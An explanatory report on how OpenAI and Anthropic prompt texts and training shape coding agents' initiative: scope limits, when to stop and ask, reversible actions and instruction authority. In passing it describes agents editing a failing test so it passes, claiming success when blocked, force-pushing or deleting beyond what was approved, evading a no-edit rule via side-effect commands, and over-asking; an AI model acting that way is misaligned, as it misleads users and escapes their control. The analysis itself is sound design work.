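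To set scope, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide* recommends describing the outcome and letting the model choose an efficient path. For coding agents, OpenAI tells developers to specify things such as reuse of existing code, the expected tests, and the acceptance criteria (the conditions that finished work must meet). Anthropic instead supplies sentences to copy. OpenAI's list fits more kinds of project, but developers have to write more of the instructions themselves.

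Acceptance criteria limit scope only if they exclude the wrong ways of meeting them. If the developer in the failing-login example writes that the work is finished when the test passes, the agent can either restore the 30-minute session or change the test to expect 15 minutes. Anthropic's prompt block for this problem tells Claude to inform the user if a test is incorrect instead of working around it. With that block in the prompt, an agent that judged the test out of date would report this and leave the test alone, even if another instruction made it act by default.

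### Three hard requests

The differences between these instructions are easier to see on borderline requests. For example, a small company's invoicing program might write dates with the month first when its customers expect the day first.

| Situation | Act block | Wait block | Closest scope instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user asks, "Why do our invoices put the month first?" | The model decides whether the user wants an edit | Explain only | Explain only |
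| The user writes, "Make our invoices put the day first", and a second file depends on the old order | Probably edit both files | Edit the first file; the second is unclear | Depends on what the change "needs" |
| During that edit, the agent notices that the program taxes the delivery charge twice | Not covered | Don't fix it; reporting not covered | Don't fix it, but report it |

The first request is a question that implies a fix. Under the wait block, the model shouldn't make the edit, because a question isn't an explicit request for one. The act block leaves the choice unclear, because its first clause favours changing the date format but its last clause tells the model to consider whether the user wanted that. One model might fix the invoices while another explains them, and both would be following the act block.

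In its instruction to report and stop, written for Fable 5, Anthropic tells the model that "the deliverable is your assessment" when the user asks a question, describes a problem or thinks out loud. The wording is good because it specifies what to hand over as well as what to leave alone. A model given only "don't edit" may treat the explanation as an unfinished job.

The instruction works less well for an agent that handles bug reports. People normally ask for a fix by describing what is wrong, so an agent following the instruction would assess every report and fix nothing. The developer should state that each report counts as a request for a fix.

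A developer who combines this instruction with the act block should say which takes precedence. Anthropic's autonomy instructions for Fable 5.1 first tell the model to proceed without asking on reversible actions that follow from the request, then immediately introduce this rule with the word "Exception". A developer who copied only the first paragraph would lose the exception. In *Proceed Without Asking*, Milco blames a paragraph nearly identical to that first one in Claude Code's system prompt for work he never approved, including errors the agent made by reading too much into what he typed. He learned of the paragraph from the agent. His explanation is plausible, but his complaint can't separate the paragraph's effect from the model's default behavior.

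The second request needs a change in another file. The company's reminder program reads the due date from each invoice and treats the first number as the month. If the agent changes only the invoices, a due date of 3 April becomes 03/04, which the program reads as 4 March, and customers get demands for payment a month early.

Most programmers would say that the request includes the second edit, but the stricter instructions don't clearly allow it. The wait block lets the model edit only what the user explicitly requests, and the user mentioned only invoices. Fable 5.1's rule lets the agent fix other things if the requested behaviour can't work without them, but day-first invoices do work without the second edit, even though they break the reminders. The reminder problem isn't an existing bug either, since the reminders work until the agent changes the invoices. A very literal model could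 finish the invoices, mention the reminders in its summary and leave them broken.

The broader wording does better. The block against over-engineering permits "clearly necessary" changes, and a model could reasonably count the second edit as one. The version for Fable 5 gives the model more reason to make that edit, because it discourages backwards-compatibility shims (here, extra code to support the old date format alongside the new one) when the model can simply change the code. But both versions leave the decision to the model. A developer could settle it by adding that a request includes any edit needed to keep the change from breaking something that works now. If the user has restricted the agent to one file, the agent should explain the conflict before it edits anything.

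In the third case, the agent notices in passing that the program charges tax twice. This bug has nothing to do with date order, so under Fable 5.1's rule the agent leaves the tax calculation alone and reports the problem as a follow-up. The block against over-engineering also rules out the fix, but it doesn't require the model to mention the bug. An agent could follow it exactly and leave the user unaware that the program is overcharging customers. Any instruction that stops an agent from fixing extra problems should also require it to report them.

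The case changes if the bug blocks the requested work. Suppose the program rejects any date whose first number is greater than 12. Once the day came first, it would reject dates such as 13 April, so the agent would have to fix that check to deliver what the user asked for. Fable 5.1's exception covers this directly, and the model only has to run the program to confirm that the new format fails without the fix.

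The model must still judge how serious a problem is. Under Fable 5.1's rule, the agent lists an overcharge alongside a slow loop in the follow-ups of its final summary, where a busy user may not see it. The developer can keep the ban on fixing such problems and ask the agent to put anything that is costing money, losing data or exposing private information at the top of its report.

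## How do they tell it to keep going, and when to stop and ask?

Developers write down the conditions under which the agent may end its turn. The simplest instruction is to keep going until the work is finished. More detailed versions also list the situations in which the agent should stop early and ask the user a question.

Asking too often and never asking both cause problems. In the forum post *Constantly asking for permission*, a developer describes an agent that kept asking for confirmation it had already received, until it could no longer get anything done. Anthropic's *A field guide to Claude Fable 5* (2026) describes the opposite risk. Claude has to act on its best guess whenever the user's instructions don't settle something, and longer tasks involve more of these guesses. If a job requires ten such guesses and the agent gets each one right 90% of the time, independently of the others,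 it gets all ten right in only about 35% of jobs.

### The GPT-4.1 reminder

The GPT-5 wording grew out of two sentences in OpenAI's April 2025 guide, *Using GPT-4.1*. These sentences tell the model that it is an agent, that it should keep going until it has completely resolved the user's query, and that it should end its turn only when it is sure the problem is solved. OpenAI recommended using this reminder with one to use tools instead of guessing and an optional one to plan before each tool call.

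OpenAI reports that the three reminders together raised GPT-4.1's score on SWE-bench Verified, a test in which a model repairs real faults in open-source programs, by "close to 20%". It isn't clear whether this is a relative gain or a gain in percentage points. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4.1 labels percentage-point gains "abs", but the figure in the guide has no such label. If the final score was the 55% that OpenAI gives for the model, the starting score was about 46% if the gain was relative, or about 35% if it was in points. OpenAI credits explicit planning with 4% in a separate experiment but gives no figure for persistence alone, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from telling the model to keep going.

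The benchmark also favors persistence, because it has no user to answer questions. OpenAI got its best score with a prompt telling the model that it already has everything it needs and should solve the problem before coming back. Stopping to ask can therefore only lower the score, which reflects the benefit of persistence but not the harm from wrongly guessing what a user wanted.

A sample run in the guide shows the intended behaviour. The bug report contains little more than the misspelled word "Typerror". In its first message, the model says the report is too vague to start debugging and lists what it needs to find out. A chatbot would normally wait for a reply at this point, but the same output also contains a tool call that lists the project's files, so the turn continues and the model starts looking for the answers itself. OpenAI's prompt also instructs the model to make any tool call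 it says it will make. In 2026, Anthropic was still writing instructions to stop models from announcing tool calls without making them.

### OpenAI's blocks for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1

For GPT-5, Kotha and colleagues kept the two GPT-4.1 sentences almost word for word, put them in "persistence" tags and added two instructions. The first is never to stop or hand the task back when uncertain, but to research or deduce the most reasonable approach and continue. The second is not to ask the human to confirm or clarify assumptions, "as you can always adjust later", but to act on the most reasonable assumption and document it for the user afterwards.

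The reason in that last line is false for some actions. An agent can adjust an edit later, but not a payment or a message already sent to a customer. Documenting the assumption helps the user find out what went wrong, but doesn't fix it.

The block also has no instruction for a task that the agent can't finish. If an expired password locks the agent out of a database, it can never be sure that it has solved the problem, but it isn't allowed to hand the task back. An agent that followed the wording strictly would have to keep looking for another way in, which a developer wouldn't want, or persuade itself that it had succeeded. A line allowing the agent to stop and report what is blocking it would fix this.

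Besides including the block, Kotha and colleagues advise developers to state the stop conditions, separate safe actions from unsafe ones, and say when the agent may hand control back to the user. They also suggest a different threshold of uncertainty for each tool. The agent should ask before using a payment tool if it has even slight doubt, but before using a search tool only if its doubt is extreme. In a coding agent, the tool that deletes files should have a much lower threshold than the one that searches text.

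They give no method for setting the thresholds, but a rough calculation based on the user's time produces the same pattern. A question is worth asking when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by the time the mistake would waste, exceeds the time the question takes. If a question takes five minutes and a mistaken payment takes 500 minutes to sort out, the agent should ask whenever its doubt is above 1%. If a mistaken search wastes ten seconds, the same question isn't worth asking even when the agent expects the search to fail.

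*GPT-5 for Coding*, a shorter sheet of tips, leaves out the thresholds. In it, OpenAI illustrates its advice on checking in only with the line against asking for confirmation. A developer who copied that example would have an agent that never checks in about its assumptions, whatever tool it was using.

Cursor's prompt for GPT-5 handles the problem better, at least for edits. According to Kotha and colleagues, it tells the model that users will see its code edits as proposals. Users can reject these proposals, so "you can always adjust later" is true of edits in Cursor.

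OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.1* reports that GPT-5.1 sometimes ended long tasks without a complete solution, and offers a stronger text in "solution_persistence" tags. The text tells the model to act as a senior programmer working alongside the user, and to carry each change through to testing and a clear explanation. It is milder than its predecessor in that it asks the model to finish within the turn "whenever feasible" and lets the user pause or redirect the work. But it goes much further in telling the model to be "extremely biased for action" and to make the change when a directive is somewhat ambiguous. If the user asks "should we do x?" and the model's answer is yes, the model should also do x.

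Under that last rule, the model treats a request for advice as permission to act on its own opinion. A user who asks "should we drop support for the old file format?" may want a view to take to a meeting, but could come back to find that the model has already removed that support. Anthropic instead instructs the model to report and stop when the user asks a question, so a company that runs both developers' models with their recommended prompts would get different responses to the same question.

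OpenAI doesn't apply this bias for action everywhere, even within the same guide. Its example instructions for an agent that books restaurant tables tell the agent not to guess the name or the time, but to ask for whichever is missing. In another example, the agent quotes an item's price back for confirmation before it makes a replacement. The bias is probably meant for code, where an unwanted edit is usually easy to undo.

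### What GPT-6 Astra may assume

GPT-6 Astra asks for clarification more readily than its predecessors, so OpenAI wrote new prompts to make it keep going. The prompts in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* are more specific than the earlier blocks because they name both actions the model should take without asking and actions it should ask about first.

| The agent may do this unasked | The agent prepares this, then asks |
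|---|---|
| Read anything the task needs | Deploy a change |
| Make a separate working copy of the project | Write to an external application |
| Resolve merge conflicts, where two people's edits overlap | Merge a pull request (a proposal to add changes to the shared code) |
| Open a draft pull request | Publish a site |

Instructions that name specific actions leave the model less to interpret than "be careful" does. Resolving merge conflicts is the riskiest item in the left column. If the agent keeps the wrong version of a line, it can drop a colleague's fix while the program still runs. The user can reverse the choice, but only after somebody notices.

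The items on the right don't stop the work. OpenAI tells the model to first do everything it is already authorised to do, so that the user approves "a concrete, reviewable result" as the final step. For a new web page, the agent would write the page, test it, and ask only whether to publish. This is better than asking at the start, because a person can judge a finished page faster and more accurately than a plan for one.

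Asking late suits approvals better than clarifications, but OpenAI's wording applies it to "clarifying questions". If a user asks for a page about "the conference" and the company is attending two, the agent could finish a page about the wrong one and waste the work. Developers would do better to have the agent ask early if the answer determines what to build, and late if it only determines whether to release the work.

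A second prompt tells the model to treat "can you…", "I want to…" and "help me…" as instructions to do the work, and not to stop after confirming that it can. A third tells it not to ask permission for anything the user authorised earlier in the session or strongly implied. This can conflict with the right-hand column, which lists publishing among the actions that wait for approval. A user who writes "update the prices and get the page live by noon" has already asked for publication. Most people would want the agent to publish in this case, and a developer can ensure that it does by stating that an explicit request counts as approval.

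OpenAI also tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or approval steps for hypothetical risks. That should reduce nagging, but it may also remove a warning that would have changed the user's decision. It would be safer to allow a warning when the agent finds evidence of a problem in the files or results it is working with.

The GPT-5 block stated that every assumption could be adjusted later, but some can't be. OpenAI corrects this weak point in its guide to GPT-6.2 by limiting the model to "reasonable, reversible assumptions", which it should state.

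### Anthropic's autonomy block

Anthropic reports that, deep into a long session, Claude Fable 5 occasionally ends a turn by stating what it will do next without making the tool call, or asks permission when it already has enough to proceed. If a turn ends with "I'll now run the tests", the work stops just as it would after a finished report. A user who is present can reply "continue". For agents that run unattended, Anthropic supplies a text that begins "You are operating autonomously".

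The opening says that the user is not watching in real time and cannot answer questions during the task, so asking "Shall I…?" will block the work. Anthropic's guide to Fable 5.1 says this opening accounts for much of the effect and tells developers to keep it as written. Anthropic publishes no comparison with and without the opening, so the size of its effect is unknown. The opening describes the agent's situation rather than only forbidding questions, which may help the model recognise other ways of stalling that the text doesn't list.

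The opening tells the agent that nobody can answer, which is false if the user is sitting at the screen. It then discourages questions that the user would gladly answer in seconds. Anthropic says that having to reply "go ahead" suits pair programming, so this opening belongs only in unattended runs. If a product needs the model to stop for particular confirmations, Anthropic advises listing them in a sentence after the opening. The instructions then contradict each other, because they tell the agent that nobody can answer and that it must ask. The developer can fix this by adding that the agent should end its turn at those points and wait for the user to return.

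The block then tells the model to check its last paragraph before ending the turn. If that paragraph is only an analysis, a question, a plan, a list of next steps, or a promise of work still to come, the model should do that work straight away. This is easier to apply than "make sure you have finished", because the model can recognise a promise in its own text without judging whether the whole job is done. It can also act on what it finds, since text followed by a tool call doesn't end the turn.

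Some of the listed forms are legitimate endings. The block allows the agent to offer follow-ups once the task is done, and a list of follow-ups looks much like a list of next steps. An analysis is the right ending when the user only asked a question, which is why Fable 5.1's version puts the exception for questions before the check. The model therefore has to consider both the paragraph's form and whether it still has to do the work the paragraph describes. OpenAI's text for GPT-6.2 contains a similar check on the final response and usefully adds that the model should make sure it has authorisation before taking the next step itself.

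The Fable 5.1 block ends by telling the model to confirm that the evidence supports the specific action before it runs a command that restarts, deletes or reconfigures something, because a familiar symptom may have a different cause. For example, if a shop's website slows down and the log shows the same warning that came before last month's crash, an agent might restart the server and empty customers' baskets when the real cause is a slow payment provider. Telling the agent to ask when unsure wouldn't prevent this, because the agent is sure of its diagnosis, whereas the evidence check makes it look for a second sign before restarting.

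Developers who use the Fable 5 version have to assemble these protections themselves. Anthropic publishes the autonomy text, the evidence check and the exception for questions separately, along with a checkpoint text containing instructions on when to pause. It recommends using the autonomy text and the checkpoint text together. With only the autonomy text, an agent would have a strong push to continue and no explicit instruction to stop before a destructive action. The Fable 5.1 block combines all of these texts in one passage and adds instructions for the model to retry after errors, gather missing information itself, and not stop because the session is long. Fable 5.2 still sometimes ends its turns early, and Anthropic has written another text for it.

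### The effect on useful questions

Anthropic warns that the Fable 5.1 block can make the model less likely to ask about ambiguous requests, and tells developers to check that trade-off on their own tasks. The wording makes this effect plausible, because the opening describes questions as blocking the work without separating requests for permission ("Shall I apply this?") from requests for clarification ("Which of the two customer databases do you mean?"). The block does let the agent stop when it is "blocked on input only the user can provide", but ambiguity seldom blocks an agent completely, since it can nearly always pick one reading and carry on.

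Anthropic's second text for Fable 5.1, headed "Delivering work", allows some questions again. Under it, the model makes routine judgement calls itself and checks in only when different readings would lead to materially different work. If a question comes up partway, the model first does everything that doesn't depend on the answer, then normally states an assumption and continues. If a wrong guess would be unsafe or make the work useless, it instead delivers its progress so far and ends the turn with the question.

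If an agent following these instructions were unsure whether a report should use British or American spelling, it would choose one and mention the choice. If it were unsure which of two databases to clean up, it would first do the work common to both, such as writing the cleanup program and testing it on a copy, and then ask which one is meant.

Anthropic recommends using both texts but says that a developer who needs a shorter prompt can use only the first and still get most of the reduction in early stops. The shorter prompt keeps the pressure to continue but loses the clearest guidance on when to ask, so it may be a poor choice for any product whose users write vague requests.

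A developer could check the trade-off with forty requests, twenty clear and twenty with an ambiguity that matters, running each with and without the block. They would count how often the agent interrupts with a question about a clear request, and how often it takes a risk by not asking about an ambiguous one. Counting only early stops, like using a benchmark with no user, would make the block look better than it is, because it misses the cases where the agent should have asked.

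Software can also reduce the delay that questions cause. OpenAI describes a tool for GPT-6.2 that lets the model send the user a question and continue with whatever doesn't depend on the answer. This removes most of the delay when the user is nearby. If the user is asleep, the work that depends on the answer still has to wait or go ahead on a guess.

Users can set the stopping point too. Osmani (2026), in *Getting the most out of Opus 5.5 in Claude and Claude Code*, advises them to hand over the whole task in one message, including what "done" looks like and when the model should stop and ask. For example, a customer can write "ask me before you touch billing" if their billing code is fragile, which a developer writing a system prompt can't know. When a long run ends, Osmani also advises users to start by reading what the agent needs from them, which is sensible if the agent has saved its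 questions for the final message.

### Reversible actions that follow from the request

Under most of the 2026 texts, the agent should proceed without asking if an action is reversible and follows from the request, and should ask otherwise. The exact conditions for stopping early differ, and the earlier OpenAI blocks have hardly any.

| Written for | Reasons to stop before the work is done |
|---|---|
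| GPT-5 | None |
| GPT-5.1 | The user pauses or redirects the work |
| Fable 5, with the checkpoint text | A destructive or irreversible action, a real change of scope, or input only the user can provide |
| Fable 5.1 | A destructive action, a real change of scope, or input only the user can provide |
| GPT-6 Astra | A clearly destructive or irreversible step, or final approval for something like a deployment |
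| GPT-6.2 | An irreversible or destructive action, a significant change of scope, a concrete block, or a decision the user must make |

The rule is short enough to fit in a prompt and covers cases nobody thought to list. But it depends on the model correctly judging what it can undo, which is harder than it looks.

A forced push to a shared repository is a good example. Programmers send their changes to the repository with a push, which the repository normally rejects if it would discard commits (saved changes) already there. A forced push overrides the rejection and replaces the shared history with the agent's version. Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy up the history of a branch, a separate line of work within the repository, and push the result. Tidying rewrites old commits, so the repository will reject an ordinary push even if nobody else has touched the branch. A forced push is the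 normal way to finish the job if the user works on the branch alone, but it can remove a fix that a colleague added that morning.

On a branch that others use, the agent should treat a forced push as destructive and ask first, even though a model might classify it as reversible because the colleague's computer probably still holds the fix. Recovery depends on somebody noticing the loss while a copy survives, and by then other people may have built on the damaged version.

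Instructions to persist increase this danger. Fable 5.1's block tells the model to retry after errors, and a refused push looks like an ordinary error that a forced push would fix. A developer can name forced pushes as an exception, or set the repository to refuse them on important branches. The agent can also push its version as a new branch, which discards nothing, and leave the user to approve replacing the old one.

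A sent email isn't reversible, since a correction doesn't make the recipient unread the first message. But if the user asked the agent to "tell Dana the meeting has moved to three", the agent already has permission to send it. A literal reading of the rule still makes the agent stop and ask, because both conditions must hold before it may proceed.

The published texts differ on whether an agent should ask before an action such as sending an email. Fable 5.1's main block tells the model to stop for destructive actions. Sending an email is not destructive, so it is unclear whether the agent must ask first. The "Delivering work" text partly resolves this by also requiring approval for "risky" actions. OpenAI's wording for GPT-6 Astra requires approval before writing to an external application, unless the user has authorised it.

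A better rule for email would depend on how much the agent has to make up. If the user specified the recipient and the message, the agent should send it. If the agent has to choose the recipient, or would be promising a refund or a date on the user's behalf, it should save a draft and ask. In an unattended run, though, Dana may arrive at the old time while the draft waits for approval.

Deleting a temporary file causes the opposite problem. Permanent deletion is irreversible and destructive, so an agent following most of these texts would stop. But if the agent made the file itself to test an idea, it could easily make the file again. If it asked about every such file, its user would soon learn to approve deletions without reading them, and might then approve one that mattered. Setting a low threshold for the whole delete tool, as Kotha and colleagues suggest, risks the same result unless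 the developer exempts the agent's own files.

Whether a file is safe to delete depends on who made it and whether anything still needs it, and its name and location aren't enough to show that. A file called "tmp_export" in a temporary folder could be the only copy of a report that another program took all night to produce. A developer could write that the agent may delete files it created during the current session once it has finished with them, but must ask before deleting any others. The agent can check whether it created a file by looking at its record of earlier tool calls, unless the harness has replaced that record with a summary that leaves the file out.

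## Why does a sentence change what an agent does?

A sentence in the prompt changes what an agent does because the model processes the whole prompt before every choice, and because it was rewarded during training for choices that fit its instructions. The first reason follows from how language models work. The second is harder to document because the companies behind the leading models don't publish their training data.

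### The prompt affects every choice

A language model writes one token at a time. From all the text so far, it calculates how likely each possible next token is, and software picks one. A decision to edit a file is a series of such tokens, and so is a decision to stop and ask. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, write the model's part in a whole run as a product of probabilities:

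P(run | q) = π(a₁ | q) × π(a₂ | q, a₁, o₁) × π(a₃ | q, a₁, o₁, a₂, o₂) × …

Here q is the prompt, π is the model, each a is a step the model writes (its reasoning and a tool call), and each o is the result of that call. The prompt appears in every term, so an instruction in it can affect every step.

An instruction that slightly changes an agent's chance of stopping at each step can have a large effect over a long run. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of ending its turn at each step. It has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 steps. If an instruction to keep going lowers the chance of stopping to 2%, the agent gets through 20 steps about 67% of the time. These numbers are invented, and a real agent's chance of stopping varies with the work.

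The instruction also shapes later choices through the actions it has already caused. In the failing login example, the agent told to act changes the test and then needs to check its edit, while the agent told to wait has no edit to check, so it writes a report. This process can work against the instruction. If an agent told to wait edits one file by mistake, the half-finished change becomes part of the text it reads, and finishing the job may look like the obvious next step.

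The sentence moves the agent in the direction the developer wanted because developers train the model further after it has learned to predict text. Without that further training, the model could read "do not edit any files" and continue with four more rules, because rules often come in lists, instead of leaving the files alone.

### Learning to vary initiative

After a model has learned to predict text, developers adjust it in post-training, using examples of good replies and scores for the model's own attempts. Training on scores is called reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Sun and colleagues use a common version in which the model attempts each prompt eight times and training compares each score with the group's average.

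A model learns to adjust its initiative only if the right amount differs between training prompts. If every task rewards finishing without questions, the model can do well by never asking, whatever the prompt tells it. If half the prompts instead include "check with me before you edit", and the scoring penalises unapproved edits only in that half, no fixed habit does well on both halves. The model then has to use the sentence to decide whether to ask first. If the wording varies enough, the model may learn what such sentences have in common and not just the individual phrases.

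OpenAI says it trained GPT-5 to work anywhere between making most decisions itself and following tight control, which fits this account. Anthropic says it trains its models to follow instructions precisely. That also fits, but it is a different claim, because a model can follow "edit only when asked" exactly without having practised the settings between that and full autonomy. The idea that either company trained its models on matched tasks with different initiative instructions is an inference.

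OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's public description of model behaviour leaves out the exact training recipe, which may change even when the desired behaviour doesn't. It also lists reasons a model may not behave as described. Training can't cover every situation, and a model can produce the right output in training for an unintended reason, then do something else in a new situation. For example, a model told "don't change any files" could learn to avoid its file-editing tool but still run a command that rewrites files as a side effect.

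### Whose instruction counts

The developer and the user may want different amounts of initiative. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's description of how its models should behave, resolves such conflicts by giving each instruction a level of authority. Root rules come first, and nobody can override them in a conversation. They are followed by OpenAI's system-level rules, the developer's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines, which are defaults that context alone can override. Tool results and quoted text have no authority by default, so a web page that tells the agent to proceed without confirmation shouldn't change what the agent does. When two instructions at the same level conflict, the later one takes precedence.

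A developer's instruction about how proactive to be outranks the user's wishes, but its wording determines how much the user can still change. In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer tells the model to tutor a student with hints and never give the full solution. When the student tells it to ignore its instructions and solve the problem, the intended reply is another hint. Similarly, a coding agent whose developer wrote "never edit files, only propose changes" should respond to "just fix it" by proposing a fix. If the developer wrote "don't edit unless the user explicitly asks", the agent should make the edit, because the user has asked for it. Developers who want users to be able to change the setting should therefore write it as a default.

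Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, ranks developers and users in a similar order. It compares a developer to a fairly trusted employer, whose reasonable instructions an employee would follow without being given reasons. It also lets developers expand or restrict what users may change. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with OpenAI's reliance on principles and rules of action. The two approaches should usually give the same result for an ordinary instruction about how eager to be. They are more likely to differ in cases that no rule covers, where a model trained on character has more discretion.

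The 2025 Model Spec also contains a root rule that an agent must work within a "scope of autonomy" that it and the user both understand. The scope covers three things:

- which smaller goals the agent may pursue
- which side effects are acceptable, such as money spent or data used
- when the agent must pause for clarification or approval

The agent has to stay inside this scope even if going outside it seems to be in the user's interest, and it has to ask if it needs a broader scope. OpenAI also warns against making the scope so narrow that users start approving everything automatically.

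The scope can also come from a product setting or the conversation. In one example, a user has turned on automatic code changes and asks the agent to fix a memory leak, so the agent edits the code without asking. In another, a user asks for a business trip to London and tells the agent to book everything. The agent first restates the job, adding a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour limit that the user never mentioned, and asks whether that is right. A developer who tells such an agent to act by default is changing behavior that the product and the conversation have already partly determined.

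Under a separate rule, the model should keep side effects small, especially irreversible ones. OpenAI's example is a user who asks the agent to unsubscribe from unread newsletters and delete old promotional emails. In the intended reply, the agent offers to show a list first and to archive the emails instead of deleting them. The user had plainly authorised the deletion, so this reply is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's later prompt for GPT-6 Astra, which tells the model not to ask permission for anything the user has already authorised. Training towards examples like this one could help explain why a model asks more often than developers want, but that is a guess, because OpenAI hasn't published what caused GPT-6 Astra's extra questions.

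OpenAI revised the Model Spec in October 2026. Mowshowitz compared the versions and found the order of authority essentially unchanged, but the rule on side effects has moved from root level to user level. An explicit instruction can now switch that rule off, whereas under the old version a developer's sentence such as "delete without checking" could not. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but he also reports an answer from Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, because users could already authorise such actions.

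Both versions describe how models are intended to behave. OpenAI says it usually writes the document for a point between the present and three months ahead, so a released model may not yet follow all of it.

### Why a fact can work better than an order

Anthropic's autonomy text opens with the statement that the user isn't watching and can't answer questions. Anthropic credits this statement, which is a fact about the situation if true, with much of the text's effect. Such a fact can change behaviour that an order doesn't, because it changes what the model infers to be helpful.

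When nobody can reply, asking a question delays the work without preventing mistakes. A model trained to be helpful, told only that nobody can reply, can work out that it shouldn't ask "Shall I go ahead?", end on a plan, or offer three options and wait. An instruction not to ask "Shall I…?" rules out only the first of these, so a model that follows instructions literally may obey it and still stop with a plan.

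OpenAI's documents support part of this explanation. The 2025 Model Spec tells the model to consider an instruction's intent and context as well as its wording, and lets contextual cues override guidelines. OpenAI also points out that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the interaction and rarely knows the user's full situation. Without the sentence, the model can't tell an unattended overnight job from a conversation with someone at the screen. Cursor's statement that users see edits as proposals similarly gives the model a reason to treat an edit as low-risk.

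The same fact can also be a good reason to be more careful about deleting things, because nobody is there to catch a mistake. If a developer states only that the user is away, the model may either keep going or take fewer risks. The rule about reversible actions settles which it should do, so the fact and the rule belong together in the prompt.

Inferences from context also need a limit. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which announced the October revision, calls for models that understand people's intentions well enough to use judgement when instructions don't cover a case. But under the revised text, as Mowshowitz quotes it, the model should not treat its prediction of what a user might eventually decide as a decision the user has already made. If context shows that the user is asleep, an agent may infer that a question will delay the work, but it shouldn't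 infer that the user would approve a payment.

Anthropic's opening may work partly because Claude saw similar sentences in training, attached to tasks where stopping to ask lowered the score. The sentence would then cue a practised way of behaving. Anthropic's advice to keep the wording as written fits this explanation, since a model working purely from the meaning should respond just as well to a paraphrase. But the advice may also be ordinary caution if Anthropic hasn't tested other wordings. A developer could compare the original opening, a close paraphrase and a plain order not to ask on the same tasks. If the paraphrase worked as well as the original and both worked better than the order, that would favour the explanation that Claude infers what to do from the sentence's meaning.

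### Experiments that train initiative

Some researchers have published methods for training initiative directly. Levy and colleagues train one component of an agent, a questioner, to decide what to look up next and when to stop. Partway through a run, they generate eight alternative questions at one step and continue the run from each. Training then favours questions that lead to the needed evidence sooner, and asking over stopping while evidence is missing.

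On MuSiQue, a set of questions that need several lookups in sequence, the trained questioner found 89.5% of the required evidence, compared with 78.3% for the same model with only a prompt, when both asked the same number of questions. When each could decide when to stop, the trained questioner asked 4.2 questions per task and the prompted one asked 5.9. Without further training, the trained questioner also more than doubled a customer-service agent's success rate on retail tasks.

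This improves the agent's initiative but doesn't make it adjustable. Nobody tells the questioner how many questions it may ask, so it gets no training in asking fewer when a developer wants fewer. Levy and colleagues also give a reason to want that control, reporting that two human raters, shown pairs of candidate questions, agreed on which was better in only 68% of cases. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, build an adjustable system, a supervising agent that can intervene more or less often without retraining, but its control is a numerical threshold rather than a sentence.

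Sun and colleagues came closer to training an agent to follow an instruction about how proactive to be. They wrote 20 preferences about how an agent should interact with its user, including when and how much it should ask, and used 12 in training. Each training task appeared 13 times: once as a precise request, and 12 times as a vague request from a simulated user with one of the preferences. The right behaviour on the same task therefore depended on what the user had stated.

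The simulated user, played by GPT-5-Nano, had the precise version of the request and used it to answer the agent's questions. The reward combined the task score, from 0 to 1, with smaller bonuses and penalties for the interaction. The agent gained 0.05 if all its questions were easy to answer from the precise request, and another 0.05 if it followed the preference. It lost 0.1 for each question the user couldn't answer and 0.5 for each one the user would have to research. It was also penalized for breaking the preference.

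The formula limits each run's total to between 0 and 1 before comparing it with the group. A completely correct run therefore gains nothing from the bonuses, and a completely failed run can't fall below zero however much it bothers the user. The penalties matter most when the agent is otherwise doing well. This seems reasonable, but it gives the agent little reason to be considerate when it is failing.

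Sun and colleagues trained a model with 36 billion parameters, and also trained versions with parts of the reward removed. These are the results for finding the code responsible for a bug, given a vague request:

| What training rewarded | Task score | Runs with only easy questions | Runs that followed the preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 38.6 | 43.7% | 69.1% |
| Task only | 56.8 | 42.5% | 57.4% |
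| Task and easy questions | 55.5 | 87.2% | 47.3% |
| Task and preferences | 53.4 | 37.8% | 94.2% |
| All three | 56.3 | 75.6% | 89.3% |

Training for task success alone improved the model's performance on the task but made it less likely to work the way the user asked. In the most striking case, compliance with a request to use JSON, a structured data format, fell from nearly 100% to about 30% during training without the preference reward. Rewarding easy questions didn't restore compliance either. The model followed users' preferences more often only when training rewarded it for doing so. This result is the best published support in this report for the account of post-training above.

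The agent also needed training to benefit from asking questions. Giving the original model a tool for asking them did not improve its results on vague requests, because it used the tool badly. After training, it asked a question in every vague coding task, up from about half, and still rarely asked when the request was precise.

The preference score counts only runs in which the agent asked at least one question, so an agent gets no credit for staying silent when the user wants no questions. One of the 20 preferences is labeled "no_ask". If the 100% rate includes users with that preference, the agent was questioning people who had told it not to. The experiment is therefore much better evidence that training can change how an agent asks questions than that it can make an agent refrain from asking.

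Real users had a more mixed response. Sun and colleagues had 33 people with programming experience work on coding tasks with the trained model, the original model and GPT-5, for a total of 300 evaluations. They gave the trained model an overall rating of 3.75, compared with 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5. The trained model asked questions in 98% of sessions, and participants judged the number about right in 79% of cases, but some complained of generic or excessive questions. GPT-5 solved 85% of the problems and the trained model 71%, so the trained model's questions apparently made up for some of its lower success rate in the ratings.

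### Instructions the model hasn't seen

Developers usually write their own eagerness instructions, so training is of limited use if the model learns to follow only the instructions it was trained on. Sun and colleagues tested the model on eight preferences they had kept out of training, and its compliance with them improved as training went on. Without the preference reward, compliance rose at first but began to fall after about 100 of the 200 training steps.

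The result shows that the behaviour can extend to new instructions of a familiar kind. All 20 preferences came from the same list and concerned how to interact with a user. None of the results shows whether a model that has learned when to ask questions will also obey "suggest changes but don't make them", which concerns a different aspect of proactivity.

The skill carried over to harder work. Sun and colleagues trained the model only to locate faulty code, then had it repair the code as well. On vague requests, its success rate rose from 29% to about 36%, and it asked 1.8 questions per session, up from 0.1. On precise requests, where there was little to ask about, its success rate fell from 55.8% to about 53%.

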